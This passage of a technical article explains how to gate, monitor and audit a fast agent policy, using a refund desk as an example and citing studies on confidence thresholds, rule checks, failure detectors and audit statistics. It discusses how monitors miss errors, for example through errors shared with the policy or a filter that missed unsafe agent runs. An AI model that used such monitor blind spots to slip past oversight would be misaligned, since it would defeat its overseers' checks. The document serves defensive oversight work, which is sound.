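With 1,000 labelled steps and a limit of 0.5%, k can be at most 4. The probability that the fast policy executes the next step wrongly is then at most 0.5%, averaged over the possible samples and next steps. At 20,000 steps a day, that allows an average of up to 100 wrong actions a day. The method needs no calibration. If the ranking is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the program has to escalate more steps. The limit applies to all steps, including those it escalates, so the selective risk can be higher and could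 be about 0.7% at 70% coverage.

The guarantee requires the labelled steps and the next one to be exchangeable, as if somebody had shuffled them together and drawn the last one at random. An agent strains this assumption in several ways:

- Steps in the same refund resemble each other, so 1,000 steps from 50 refunds contain less information than 1,000 steps from different refunds.
- The mix of requests changes at Christmas or when the shop adds a product, and fraudsters may learn which wording gets a refund approved.
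- Changing the threshold changes what happens later in a task. The method assumes that a higher threshold can only remove wrong actions, but an escalation can take the agent into a situation where the fast policy makes a new mistake.

The desk can reduce these problems by labelling whole refunds that the gated agent has handled recently and by repeating the work after any change. The average error rate can also be low while the rate among payments is high, so payments need their own limit and labels.

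### Learning when to defer

A gate uses only the fast policy's confidence to determine whether to escalate, but the right decision also depends on what the large model can do. In Wu and Lim's later runs, REFLEX handled the same 66 tasks without escalation whichever large model it used. When the large models worked alone on the other 34 tasks, Kimi K3 solved 100%, Qwen3.8-Max 76.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 58.8%. The best confidence threshold for Kimi may therefore be too high for DeepSeek.

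Learning to defer addresses this by training a model to decide when to hand over a case. During training, the model pays M whenever it acts and is wrong. If it defers, it pays E, plus M if the expert is wrong. The ideal result is to defer when

(expert's chance of being right) − (fast policy's chance of being right) > E/M.

This is the corrected cost rule with a separate estimate of the large model's reliability for each situation. A trained deferral model could learn, for example, that GPT-6 Sol handles return periods well but cannot tell who tore a dress, and send the question about the dress to a person.

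The training needs examples that show whether both the expert and the fast policy were right. With a suitable training objective, a flexible enough model and enough data, the learned rule approaches the best possible one for situations like those in the examples. The training sets no fixed limit on errors in use, and the rule can become outdated when the company replaces the large model or the agent starts reaching different situations. *LoMASA* (2026), which describes a sales assistant for preparing quotes, avoids this training by setting thresholds on calibrated confidence to meet a target error rate, with a person as the last stage.

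### When the agent's situations change

JevAgentHarness, which Zhu and colleagues released in October 2026, combines a confidence gate with training on situations the agent itself reaches, much as DAgger does. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) tested its own implementation of the system, with StartLux-27B as the decision model and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the large model. On unfamiliar tasks, the agent solved 81% of the household games in ALFWorld and 50% of the grid missions in BabyAI, but only 4% of the tasks in TextCraft, where a player must make items in the right order from limited materials.

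The gate's failure to stop harmful decisions by the fast model, which the paper suggests as the cause, can't fully explain the agent's low score. StartLux-27B solved 63% of the same TextCraft tasks with no large model, so the agent should have done about as well even if the gate had let every decision through. Something else in the combination of models or in this implementation must have lowered the score.

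In *Think Once, Act Fast*, the large model instead writes a reusable aid when the agent runs into trouble during training. An aid might record completed steps or predict what an action will use up, and the program adds its output to the decision model's later inputs. With these aids, StartLux-27B solved 71% of the unfamiliar TextCraft tasks. Requests to the large model for new aids fell from 22 in the first half of training to 3 in the second half on ALFWorld, and from 126 to 75 on BabyAI.

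## What catches an error made with high confidence?

The refund desk's 56 daily confident errors are all above the confidence threshold, so catching them requires checks that don't depend on the fast policy's confidence. A program can compare an action with written rules, check what the action changed, or use a separate model to predict failure. These checks miss different errors, and some detect an error only after it has done damage.

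| Check | Information it uses | Errors it misses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on preconditions | The proposed action and the current records | Wrong actions that the rules allow | Before the action |
| Test of the resulting state | The records after the action | Whatever the test does not cover | After the action |
| Repetition or progress detector | Recent actions and their results | A wrong action that succeeds at the first attempt | After some wasted steps |
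| Novelty detector | How much the input differs from past inputs | Wrong choices in familiar situations | Before the action |
| Learned failure predictor | The task so far, or the policy's internal activity | Failures unlike those it can recognise | During the task, often late |

### Rules checked before the action

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested rules on a simulated airline's service desk. The airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbade. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a cheap language model. In 78% of its failures, it left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error.

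Four short programs then read each proposed change and the current records, and blocked the change if it broke a rule. One allowed a cancellation only if the fare, booking time, insurance and flight status permitted it. The agent received the reason for a block and could try something else. Adding these programs raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that test was smaller.

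The rules are checked against the records, so neither the model's confidence nor the customer's story affects them. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the rules handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while no version without them did so more than once in 16 runs.

A rule can also be wrong. All 161 of the cancellation rule's blocks were correct, but 40 of the baggage rule's 42 were mistaken, so a developer needs to review what each rule blocks. Rules add little when the tools already refuse forbidden requests. In a simulated shop with such tools, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with extra rules and in 40 of 64 without them.

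One rule enforced by the program can be enough to prevent a particular kind of error. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), an agent had to log a successful verification before changing any record. Without enforcement, 4.3% of its changes came before that step. When the program enforced the rule, none of its 467 changes did, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before.

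*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking an action before the agent takes it, because the agent can retry an action that was wrongly refused, while a later test may not cover the part of a file or record that the action damaged. The paper assumes that the agent makes mistakes but does not try to get around the check.

Rules work only where a program can check them using the request and the records. A program can check that the warehouse has scanned a parcel before a refund is paid, but it can't check whether the courier or the customer tore a returned dress, because no database field records that. The scanning rule also misses some errors. If the warehouse has scanned two parcels from the same customer and the fast policy refunds the wrong one, the rule still allows the payment.

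### Tests of what the action changed

An agent can choose the right action and still do harm if it misjudges whether the action worked. If the desk's payment request times out after the bank has already paid, an agent that treats the timeout as a failure will pay again.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana simulated such faults in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026). Their program reads the records after an unclear response and repeats the action only if the intended change is missing. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20% with the program, and the success rate rose from 64% to 100%. Each figure comes from 25 runs.

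Some duplicates are hard to prevent because a database may take a moment to show a change. If the program reads an old copy, it repeats an action that already happened. Incomplete tests cause the opposite mistake of accepting a faulty action, as when a test checks only whether an invoice exists and passes one with the wrong amount.

A test derived from the action the fast policy chose shows only that the action went through, so it can't catch a confident choice of the wrong action. If the policy refunds $50 for order 1 when the customer returned order 2, the test "the customer has received $50 for order 1" still passes. To catch the mistake, the program has to compare the refund with the customer's request, which it can do before paying. *Soteria* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a tool call's inputs and the history of earlier calls before execution, then checks the result afterwards.

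### Detecting loops

When Jev kept walking into the same wall, it was in a loop that the program can easily detect without a model, by counting consecutive failed actions, repeated actions, and unchanged results. At the refund desk, the program could hand a case to the large model once the fast policy has looked up the same order three times.

A detector that looks for repeated actions can react only after some repetition, so it limits wasted time but will not stop a wrong refund that goes through at once. Some repetition is also legitimate, such as checking every hour whether a parcel has arrived, so a developer has to decide how much repetition to allow for different actions.

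### Robots that act faster than a large model can check

A robot's fast policy often acts too quickly for a large model to approve each movement. *Leap-VLA* (2026) cites Helix, in which a 7-billion-parameter model runs 7 to 9 times a second and an 80-million-parameter policy runs 200 times a second, or 22 to 29 times for each run of the large model. *UniFS* (2026) gives typical rates of 1 to 5 times a second for the large model and 20 to 50 for the fast policy. Monitors for robots have to work within these limits, and many of them read the policy's activations, the numbers it computes internally while choosing a movement.

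Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, used activations to estimate how much of a task remains. They fitted a simple linear formula to successful demonstrations, so they needed no examples of failure. If successful runs take μ steps on average, the monitor's score at step t is

estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ).

A high score means that the robot is behind schedule. In simulation, they compared this monitor with SAFE-LSTM, a failure predictor that also learns from failed runs. With thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of successful runs, the two caught these shares of the failures:

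| Monitor | By a quarter of the run | By half | By three quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

Some failures had probably not begun by the halfway point, which would explain part of the low early figures. But the progress probe missed more than a third of the failures altogether.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested novelty detectors, which measure how unusual the camera images are. On tasks from their training, two such detectors reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, meaning that a failed run usually got a higher alarm score than a successful one. On new tasks, both fell to about 0.66, while the progress probe stayed at 0.90. The detectors probably did worse because every image from a new task looks unusual, whether or not the robot is doing well. A novelty detector at the refund desk would similarly flag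 every refund for a newly launched product but miss the error when the fast policy opened the wrong order for a familiar-looking request.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, separated the activations into components with understandable meanings, such as "the gripper is about to close" or "the robot has grasped the bowl". Their monitor learns how these components behave in successful and failed runs. In simulation with the robot policy π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successful runs. The alarm typically came 10 steps after the failure began.

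Results on a physical robot were less consistent. When the robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. It typically raised the alarm two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm. When the robot had to stack cups, the monitor caught every attempt that failed on the second cup but none that failed on the first. There were too few attempts to estimate the monitor's reliability well.

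Several detectors together can cover more kinds of failure than one, but their false alarms can also add up. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which uses one detector for erratic movements and another for steady movements that do not advance the task.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

An accurate alarm is of little use if the robot can no longer recover. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved simulated robot runs at regular intervals and restarted them from these points 128,340 times to see whether the robot could still complete the task. One of their two policies, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 times on a set of varied tasks. Only 14 of those runs had a saved point from which continuing was likely enough to succeed. A scripted recovery movement, which backs the arm away before the policy continues, raised the number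 to 34. In these 34 runs, the last such point typically came at step 64 of 220.

A monitor that checked for lack of progress caught 88% of the failures, but its alarms came at step 133 on average. By then, stopping mainly avoided the rest of a hopeless attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that resetting the robot costs ten times as much as a typical successful run. Under that assumption, acting on the alarms would lower the cost per completed task only if fewer than 1.01% of successful runs triggered one. The actual share was 7.25%, and the cost per completed task rose by 28%.

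Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would help only if it raised false alarms on no more than about 3% of successful runs. None of the monitors tested was clearly better than leaving the robot alone on the two strong policies, which failed in 11% to 14% of runs. On deliberately weakened policies, one monitor improved on leaving the robot alone in three of six tests.

All the failures in this study were runs that exceeded the time limit, so ignoring one only wasted time. The refund desk could accept far more false alarms on a $50 payment, as long as the alarm comes before the money is sent.

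### Did the action help, or will the task succeed?

A learned monitor's usefulness depends on its task. Liu and colleagues compared Jev choosing the next action in a simulated household with Jev judging recorded actions.

As an actor, Jev completed 70.8% of tasks with two independent subgoals, such as putting two pencils in a drawer. It completed only 14.7% of tasks in which the order mattered, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. To find out why, Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent was already at the destination with an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. Jev gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to actions towards the missing step. When they removed the placement from the goal, leaving only "heat a mug", the missing step's share rose to 77.6%. Jev could therefore identify the necessary step, but it favoured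 the easier subgoal when the goal included both. A general reminder to consider dependencies made little difference to any of the six models they tested.

For the judging test, they used 462 recordings and showed Jev each one from beginning to end, without the official result. They asked about every action in two ways, and Jev gave these average scores:

| Type of action | "Will the task succeed after this action?" | "Did this action help achieve the goal?" |
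|---|---|---|
| Completed a subgoal | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Other | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Changed nothing | 0.58 | 0.30 |

Within a single recording, the average gap between actions that completed a subgoal and actions that changed nothing was 0.05 with the question about success and 0.36 with the question about help. The question about success has the same correct answer for every action in a recording. If the hot mug ends up on the table, the correct answer is yes both for heating the mug and for looking around the same room twice. Asking whether an action helped gives different answers for useful and useless actions.

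The judge also needs the steps that came later. In one recording, the agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out, heated it and put it back. Given only the steps up to each action, Jev scored the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. Adding the immediate results made both scores even less accurate, at 0.90 and 0.18. With the whole recording, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76.

A version of Jev that approves actions during the task would therefore tend to repeat the mistake it makes as an actor. Liu and colleagues conclude that decision models are better suited to scoring actions after a task ends. They used such scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 82.9% of the household tasks, compared with 72.8% when trained on final results alone. When the scores came from the question about success instead, the model completed 69.3%. On a simulated shopping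 site, scores from the question about help raised the success rate from 56.8% to 71.4%. Jev's scores cost $22 to $30 per training run. The refund desk could use the same method to improve its fast policy from finished refunds, but not to stop a payment.

### A monitor compared with random advice

Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, tested whether Jev could supervise an agent while it worked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 carried out tasks in a computer terminal, and the program consulted a controller at four fixed kinds of moment:

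- after two or more failed commands in a row
- after a repeated command or result
- when the agent asked to finish
- every ten steps.

When the agent asked to finish, the controller could accept the request or tell the agent to verify its work. At the other moments, the controller could let the agent continue, tell it to investigate or recover, or abandon the run.

Vats compared five arrangements: no controller, fixed rules, the small language model Claude Haiku 5.5, Jev, and a placebo. The placebo chose at random, with each choice as likely as it had been for Jev in earlier trials. Each arrangement attempted 21 tasks three times, for a total of 315 trials.

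| Controller | Solved | Average cost per trial | Cost compared with no controller | Requests to verify per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 17.7 cents | – | – |
| Rules | 73.0% | 19.1 cents | +24% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | 21.3 cents | +47% | 1.30 |
| Jev | 73.0% | 20.6 cents | +19% | 0.51 |
| Placebo | 71.4% | 15.6 cents | −2% | 0.33 |

The percentage changes in cost compare the arrangements task by task, so they differ from the changes in average cost. Jev made the agent 19% more expensive without changing the share of tasks it solved. Jev's own calls were 0.11% of the spending. The rest of the increase arose because Sonnet did extra work, partly after requests to verify and partly because the runs were longer throughout. With 21 tasks, the test could have missed a change of about 11 points in the success rate, but the cost increase was spread across 15 of the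 tasks.

Random placebo messages at the same kinds of moment left the cost almost unchanged, so interruptions alone did not raise it. But Jev sent verification requests more often than the placebo sent messages, so the difference may be due to the number of messages as well as their timing.

Jev's judgements contained useful information. Vats took 53 requests to finish from the runs without a controller, gave them to Jev, and compared its answers with the final results. Jev would have accepted 24, including one from a failed run, and asked for verification of the other 29, which included six of the seven failures. But the other 23 flagged runs were already correct, and checking them could only cost money or spoil the result. On average, Jev gave a 50% probability that the work was complete, when it was complete in 87% of cases.

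In most failures, there was no such moment to intervene. Of the 17 failed runs without a controller, ten reached the time or spending limit. Ending them early would have saved money, but no controller abandoned a run in any of the 315 trials.

### Why rare errors produce needless interventions

When errors are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of actions that are wrong, h the share of wrong actions that the monitor flags, and f the share of right actions that it flags. The share of alarms that are justified is

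p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

For Jev's 29 requests to verify, this share was 6/29, or 21%. Errors at the refund desk are much rarer. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. It would flag about 50 of the 56 errors among the fast policy's 14,000 daily actions, but also about 697 right actions, so 93% of its alarms would be false. If the desk used the monitor only on the 1,000 payment decisions in the earlier example, 43 of which were wrong, it would flag about 39 errors and 48 right decisions, so nearly half of its alarms would be justified.

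The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. If each of the 747 alarms sends the action to GPT-6 Sol at 2 cents, the reviews cost about $15 a day. If Sol corrected all 50 errors, the reviews would be worthwhile if the average error cost more than 30 cents. Telling an agent that it has probably made a mistake is riskier, because the agent may abandon a correct approach.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk using a failure predictor with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required several pieces of information, the success rate fell from 64% to about 38% with MiniMax-M2.1 and by at most four percentage points with GLM-4.7.

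Here, let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Success changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d,

so intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to help. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose by up to 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot with 50 tasks to estimate these rates before switching on a monitor. They also calculated that perfect failure prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points, because the agents often failed to make use of the correction.

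A monitor can learn to predict whether intervention will help, rather than whether an action will fail. If a refund is bound to fail because the shop has lost the customer's records, the large model can do nothing about it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, trained a monitor to predict the benefit of intervening instead of failure, keeping the inputs and type of model the same. On household tasks, this reduced the average loss compared with the best available choice from 0.51 to 0.09, but the gains were small on two reasoning tests.

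### When the monitor makes the same mistake

A second model adds little protection if it is wrong in the same cases as the fast policy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

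Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong at the same time in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible. At the refund desk, a monitor that wrongly accepts 5% of bad actions would let through about three of the 56 confident errors if its mistakes were independent of the fast policy's, but could let through all 56 if it accepted the kinds of action that the fast policy gets wrong.

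Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that when models graded texts against written criteria, three language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors. The expected figure would have been 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Larger models from the same three companies also tended to repeat these errors. Some of the "errors" may come from unwritten standards among the human graders, since Jev and the language models mostly gave lower marks than people did. The overlap could therefore be smaller on matters of fact.

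*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. The errors of a large model and a fast policy trained on its logs probably overlap too, so the large model may miss some of the policy's errors when it checks them. A monitor that reads the policy's activations may also miss errors. If a robot's policy mistakes a bowl for a plate, for example, its activations may look like those of a successful run.

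Using a monitor from another company does not reliably solve this problem. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading their activations, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between individual models mattered more than the choice of family.

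Their study also describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The developer asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "the parcel arrived within the return period" and "the parcel arrived after the return period ended". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

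Information from outside the models can catch some errors made with high confidence. For example, the order number that a warehouse scans from a returned parcel does not depend on how any model read the customer's message. A rule that compares this number with that of the order about to be refunded can stop a payment for the wrong order, even if the fast policy and the large model would both have chosen that order.

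## How often must the large model review routine actions?

The refund desk could have the large model review routine actions to measure how often the fast policy errs, to notice when it starts erring more often, or to stop wrong actions before they do harm. Each purpose needs a different amount of review. An audit happens after the action, so it can measure errors and reveal a change in how often they occur, but it can't stop the action.

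| Purpose | How much review is enough | Does an audit after the action help? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the error rate | Depends on the total number of audits | Yes |
| Noticing a change | Depends on the share of actions audited | Yes, if it follows soon after the action |
| Preventing harm | Every action that could do the harm | Only by preventing repeats |

Reviewing a random sample of actions is a poor way to prevent harm, even if the review comes before the actions are taken. If the large model reviewed a random 5% of the fast policy's 14,000 daily actions in advance, it would check about three of the 56 wrong ones, and the other 53 would take effect.

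Auditing all of the fast policy's actions afterwards would keep its speed but not its savings. At 1.2 cents a call, 14,000 audits by GPT-6 Sol would cost $168 a day. That would raise the desk's daily total from about $76 to $244, slightly more than having Sol choose every action. Auditing 5% of the fast policy's actions would cost $8.40 a day.

### How many audits a low error rate takes

Suppose the desk audits n randomly chosen actions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

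(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use it when they had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that did not occur in a trial.

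A 5% audit at the refund desk covers 700 actions a day. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the desk needs 3,000 audits without an error, which takes 4.3 days. At the actual rate of 0.4%, it would find an average of 2.8 errors a day and would almost never complete 3,000 audits without one. Even a policy with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail this test 78% of the time by making at least one error in the 3,000 audited actions.

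*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the rule is no longer so simple once an event has occurred. The 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7 with one error and about 6.3 with two. The desk would then need 4,700 or 6,300 audits to show the same limit, and it would have to set that number before starting.

For REFLEX, one of Jev's 251 unescalated decisions was invalid, so the same arithmetic gives 4.7/251, or 1.9%, which is the earlier limit of about 2%. Wu and Lim also report that none of the decisions was unsafe, but by the rule of three, up to 1.2% of such decisions could still be unsafe, or 167 a day at the refund desk. For tasks without any escalation, the 65 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 4.6%.

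These limits are somewhat too low if errors cluster within tasks. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated eight equally good systems working on ten tasks from each of 40 software projects. An analysis that treated all the tasks as independent wrongly declared one system better than another in 18.8% of the simulations. Analysing the results by project reduced the error rate to 3.5%.

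The desk also needs a separate limit for each kind of step. If 1,000 of the 14,000 daily actions are payment decisions, a 5% audit covers 50 of them a day, so 3,000 clean audits would take 60 days. Complaints cannot replace these audits, because a customer who is overpaid has little reason to report it.

### How soon an audit reveals a change

Suppose a change to the shop's website causes the fast policy to apply the wrong return rule whenever a customer mentions a gift card. If the desk audits each action with probability q, an average of

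1/q

of these faulty actions occur by the time it audits the first one. At 5%, that is 20. About one time in 20, it takes nearly 60. If customers mention gift cards every few minutes, the desk audits a faulty action within a couple of hours, but if they do so once a day, it takes nearly three weeks.

The large model still decides the 6,000 steps that the fast policy escalates each day, but those decisions would not reveal this fault, because the fast policy is confident about gift cards and does not escalate them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes the same problem in companies that release changes to AI products based on automated tests. In its example, the company runs a trial with real users only when the test score changes by between −3.0 and +2.9 percentage points. If larger gains in the score stop helping users, the remaining trials can give the same results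 as before. Schultzberg's remedy is to run trials on a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise release without one.

A single audited error may not look like a change, since the desk finds two or three a day anyway. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard method for detecting a lasting rise. To watch for an increase from 0.4% to 1.2%, the program keeps a score that starts at 0 and updates it after each audit:

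- If the action was wrong, it adds ln(1.2/0.4), or 1.10.
- If the action was right, it subtracts ln(0.996/0.988), or 0.008.
- If the score falls below 0, it resets the score to 0.

At the normal error rate, 250 audits contain about one error, so the score gains 1.1, loses 2.0 and stays near 0. At the higher rate, they contain about three errors, and the score rises by 1.3. Suppose the program raises an alarm when the score reaches 5. By a standard approximation, it would raise a false alarm about once every 80 days and detect the higher error rate after about 840 audits, or 1.2 days. By then the fast policy would have made about 130 more errors than usual. With a 1% audit rate, 840 audits would take six days, and the policy would make about 670 extra errors in that time.

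### Checking the results every day

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes the desk chose the number of audits in advance. A manager who recalculates it every day and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong much more often than 5% of the time. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 results and recalculated the interval after every result. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the series. A confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%, though its final interval was wider on average.

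Imaginary bets are one way to build a confidence sequence. Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and stakes half their current money on each audited action being correct, at odds that would be fair if the error rate were 0.1%. Each error halves the money, and each correct action multiplies it by about 1.0005. If the true error rate is 0.1% or more, the bettor gains nothing on average, and the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the money reaches $20, the desk can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, however often it has checked.

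Without errors, the bettor reaches $20 after about 6,000 audits, twice as many as the rule of three requires. But the desk can continue after an error by doing about 1,400 more audits. Ameur and colleagues obtain a full interval by betting against every possible rate and keeping those not yet ruled out.

Their guarantee assumes that the agent doesn't change and that tasks arrive independently from a fixed mix. It is therefore better suited to measurement than to detecting changes, so the desk still needs a method like CUSUM to detect them. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions extensions of the betting method, called e-detectors, that look for changes.

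The desk must also decide how many past audits to include in its current estimate. Lee and Wong (2026) analyse this for programs that choose among several language models in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*. If the program audits a share ρ of requests and uses the audits from the last W requests, random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ρW), but the error from outdated results grows with the amount of change during those W requests. A higher audit rate therefore lets the program use a shorter, more recent period.

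In their simulation, which had two sudden changes and a 28% audit rate, a program that used recent audits achieved 97.6% of the best possible result, and one that used all past audits did equally well. A program that stopped updating after its first 400 requests achieved 96.9%. The choice of audit period made little difference in that test, but a payment fault could do the refund desk far more harm than a slightly worse choice of model did in the simulation.

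### Where to spend the audits

Auditing every kind of action at the same rate wastes many audits on steps that rarely go wrong. In the earlier example, the fast policy gets 43 of 1,000 payment decisions wrong and 13 of the other 13,000 actions. If the desk audits 5% of each, it finds about 2.8 of these errors a day. If it instead uses 400 of those 700 audits on payments and 300 on everything else, it finds about 17.5.

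The raw result is then misleading, because 17.5 errors in 700 audits suggests an error rate of 2.5%. To correct it, the desk divides each error by the probability with which it chose to audit that action. The estimated total is

17.2/0.40 + 0.3/0.023 = 43 + 13 = 56,

which is 0.4% of 14,000. The program must record the probability when it draws the sample, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

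To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, Ameur and colleagues make the audit probability proportional to √(m(1 − m)), where m is the predicted error rate for that kind of action. The desk would then audit 23% of payments and 3.6% of other actions. The typical error in a day's estimate would fall from 32 wrong actions to 22, about as much as if the desk doubled the number of audits. The gain depends on how much error rates differ between kinds of action. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the uniform audit's variance, a measure of random error, was only 7.7% higher than the best possible.

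If losing money matters more than the number of errors, the refund desk can also multiply the probability by the cost of a mistake, including its effect on later steps. Opening an order therefore deserves more audits than closing a ticket, because a mistake there can affect later steps. *BRA-Audit* (2026) does something similar for groups of cooperating agents, placing a limited number of checks where unchecked information would otherwise spread to later work.

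Unfamiliar situations are also worth auditing more often. Lee and Wong suggest a higher audit rate for a newly launched model than for an established one. The desk could likewise raise the rate for a new product or an unusual kind of request. When it has too few results to predict error rates, it can begin with a uniform sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes starting with a fixed audit rate and later switching to adaptive probabilities.

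The random sample must include some ordinary steps on which the fast policy is confident. If audits never cover a kind of action, no statistical correction can recover its error rate, and a fault there can continue indefinitely. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model that audited every action detected 81.5% of 81 unsafe runs. When it audited only the actions that triggered a filter, it made about 71% fewer calls and raised fewer false alarms, but detected only 72.8% of the unsafe runs.

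The full audit caught ten unsafe runs that no other check caught. In half of these, the filter failed because the log identified clicks by number, so the filter could not tell which button the agent had pressed. A small random sample of the actions that the filter ignored could have exposed this weakness. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives auditors wide discretion but also recommends choosing some audits at random, so that trends remain meaningful.

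The minimum audit rate should not be too low. If the desk audits 1% of ordinary lookups at random, an average of 100 faulty lookups will occur by the time it audits one. Each error it finds also counts as 100 errors in the estimate, so one chance discovery can change the estimate a great deal.

### When the reviewer is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer recognises every error and never objects to a correct action. Suppose instead that GPT-6 Sol catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct actions. In 700 random audits with an error rate of 0.4%, it would flag about 2.2 real errors and 7.0 correct actions. Only 24% of its flags would be real errors, and it would flag 1.3% of all audited actions, more than three times the true error rate.

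If s is the share of errors that the reviewer catches and f the share of right actions that it flags, the corrected estimate is

error rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

Here the correction gives (1.316% − 1%)/(80% − 1%) = 0.4%. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. When errors are rare, the correction needs an accurate value of f, the reviewer's false-alarm rate. If the real rate were 1.2% and the desk still assumed 1%, the estimate would be 0.65% instead of 0.4%.

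The correction also fails if s and f were measured on a different kind of case from those being corrected. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three automatic judges of web agents, which recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third of recordings but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. In a simulation of four agents whose cases differed in this way, the corrected success rates were off by 17 percentage points on average, and none of 250 attempts ranked the agents correctly. Taking a majority vote among repeated judgements does not reliably help, because if the judge is usually wrong about a certain kind of case, more votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

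Shared mistakes are a particular concern for the refund desk. GPT-6 Sol might catch 80% of errors in a test but only half of the errors that the fast policy learned from Sol's logs. If the desk relied on the 80% figure, it would estimate an error rate of 0.25% when the true rate was 0.4%.

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people label a random sample of the cases that the automatic judge has assessed. The program starts with a prediction for every case, which can draw on the judge's verdict. For each case that a person checked, it adds

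(person's verdict − prediction) / probability of the check.

The average is correct even if the predictions are poor, as long as the person's verdicts are right. In their simulations with many kinds of case, having people label a random 12% of cases kept the average error at about 2 percentage points. Estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each kind of case still left an average error of 7.7 points after 4,800 labels.

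At the refund desk, people could check all nine of Sol's daily flags and a random 5% of the 691 actions it passed, or about 44 checks a day. Checking the flags would remove the false alarms at once, but the random sample would measure missed errors slowly. Sol misses only about one error every two days, and people would find one about every five weeks. The company could learn more quickly by adding invented errors to Sol's queue and counting how many it catches, although these may be easier to spot than real ones.

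### Reviewing on a schedule or when something happens

A fixed random schedule produces figures that the desk can compare from week to week. Event-triggered review uses the reviewer's time where help is most likely to matter. Robotics researchers have studied event-triggered review as a way to reduce how often DAgger queries an expert.

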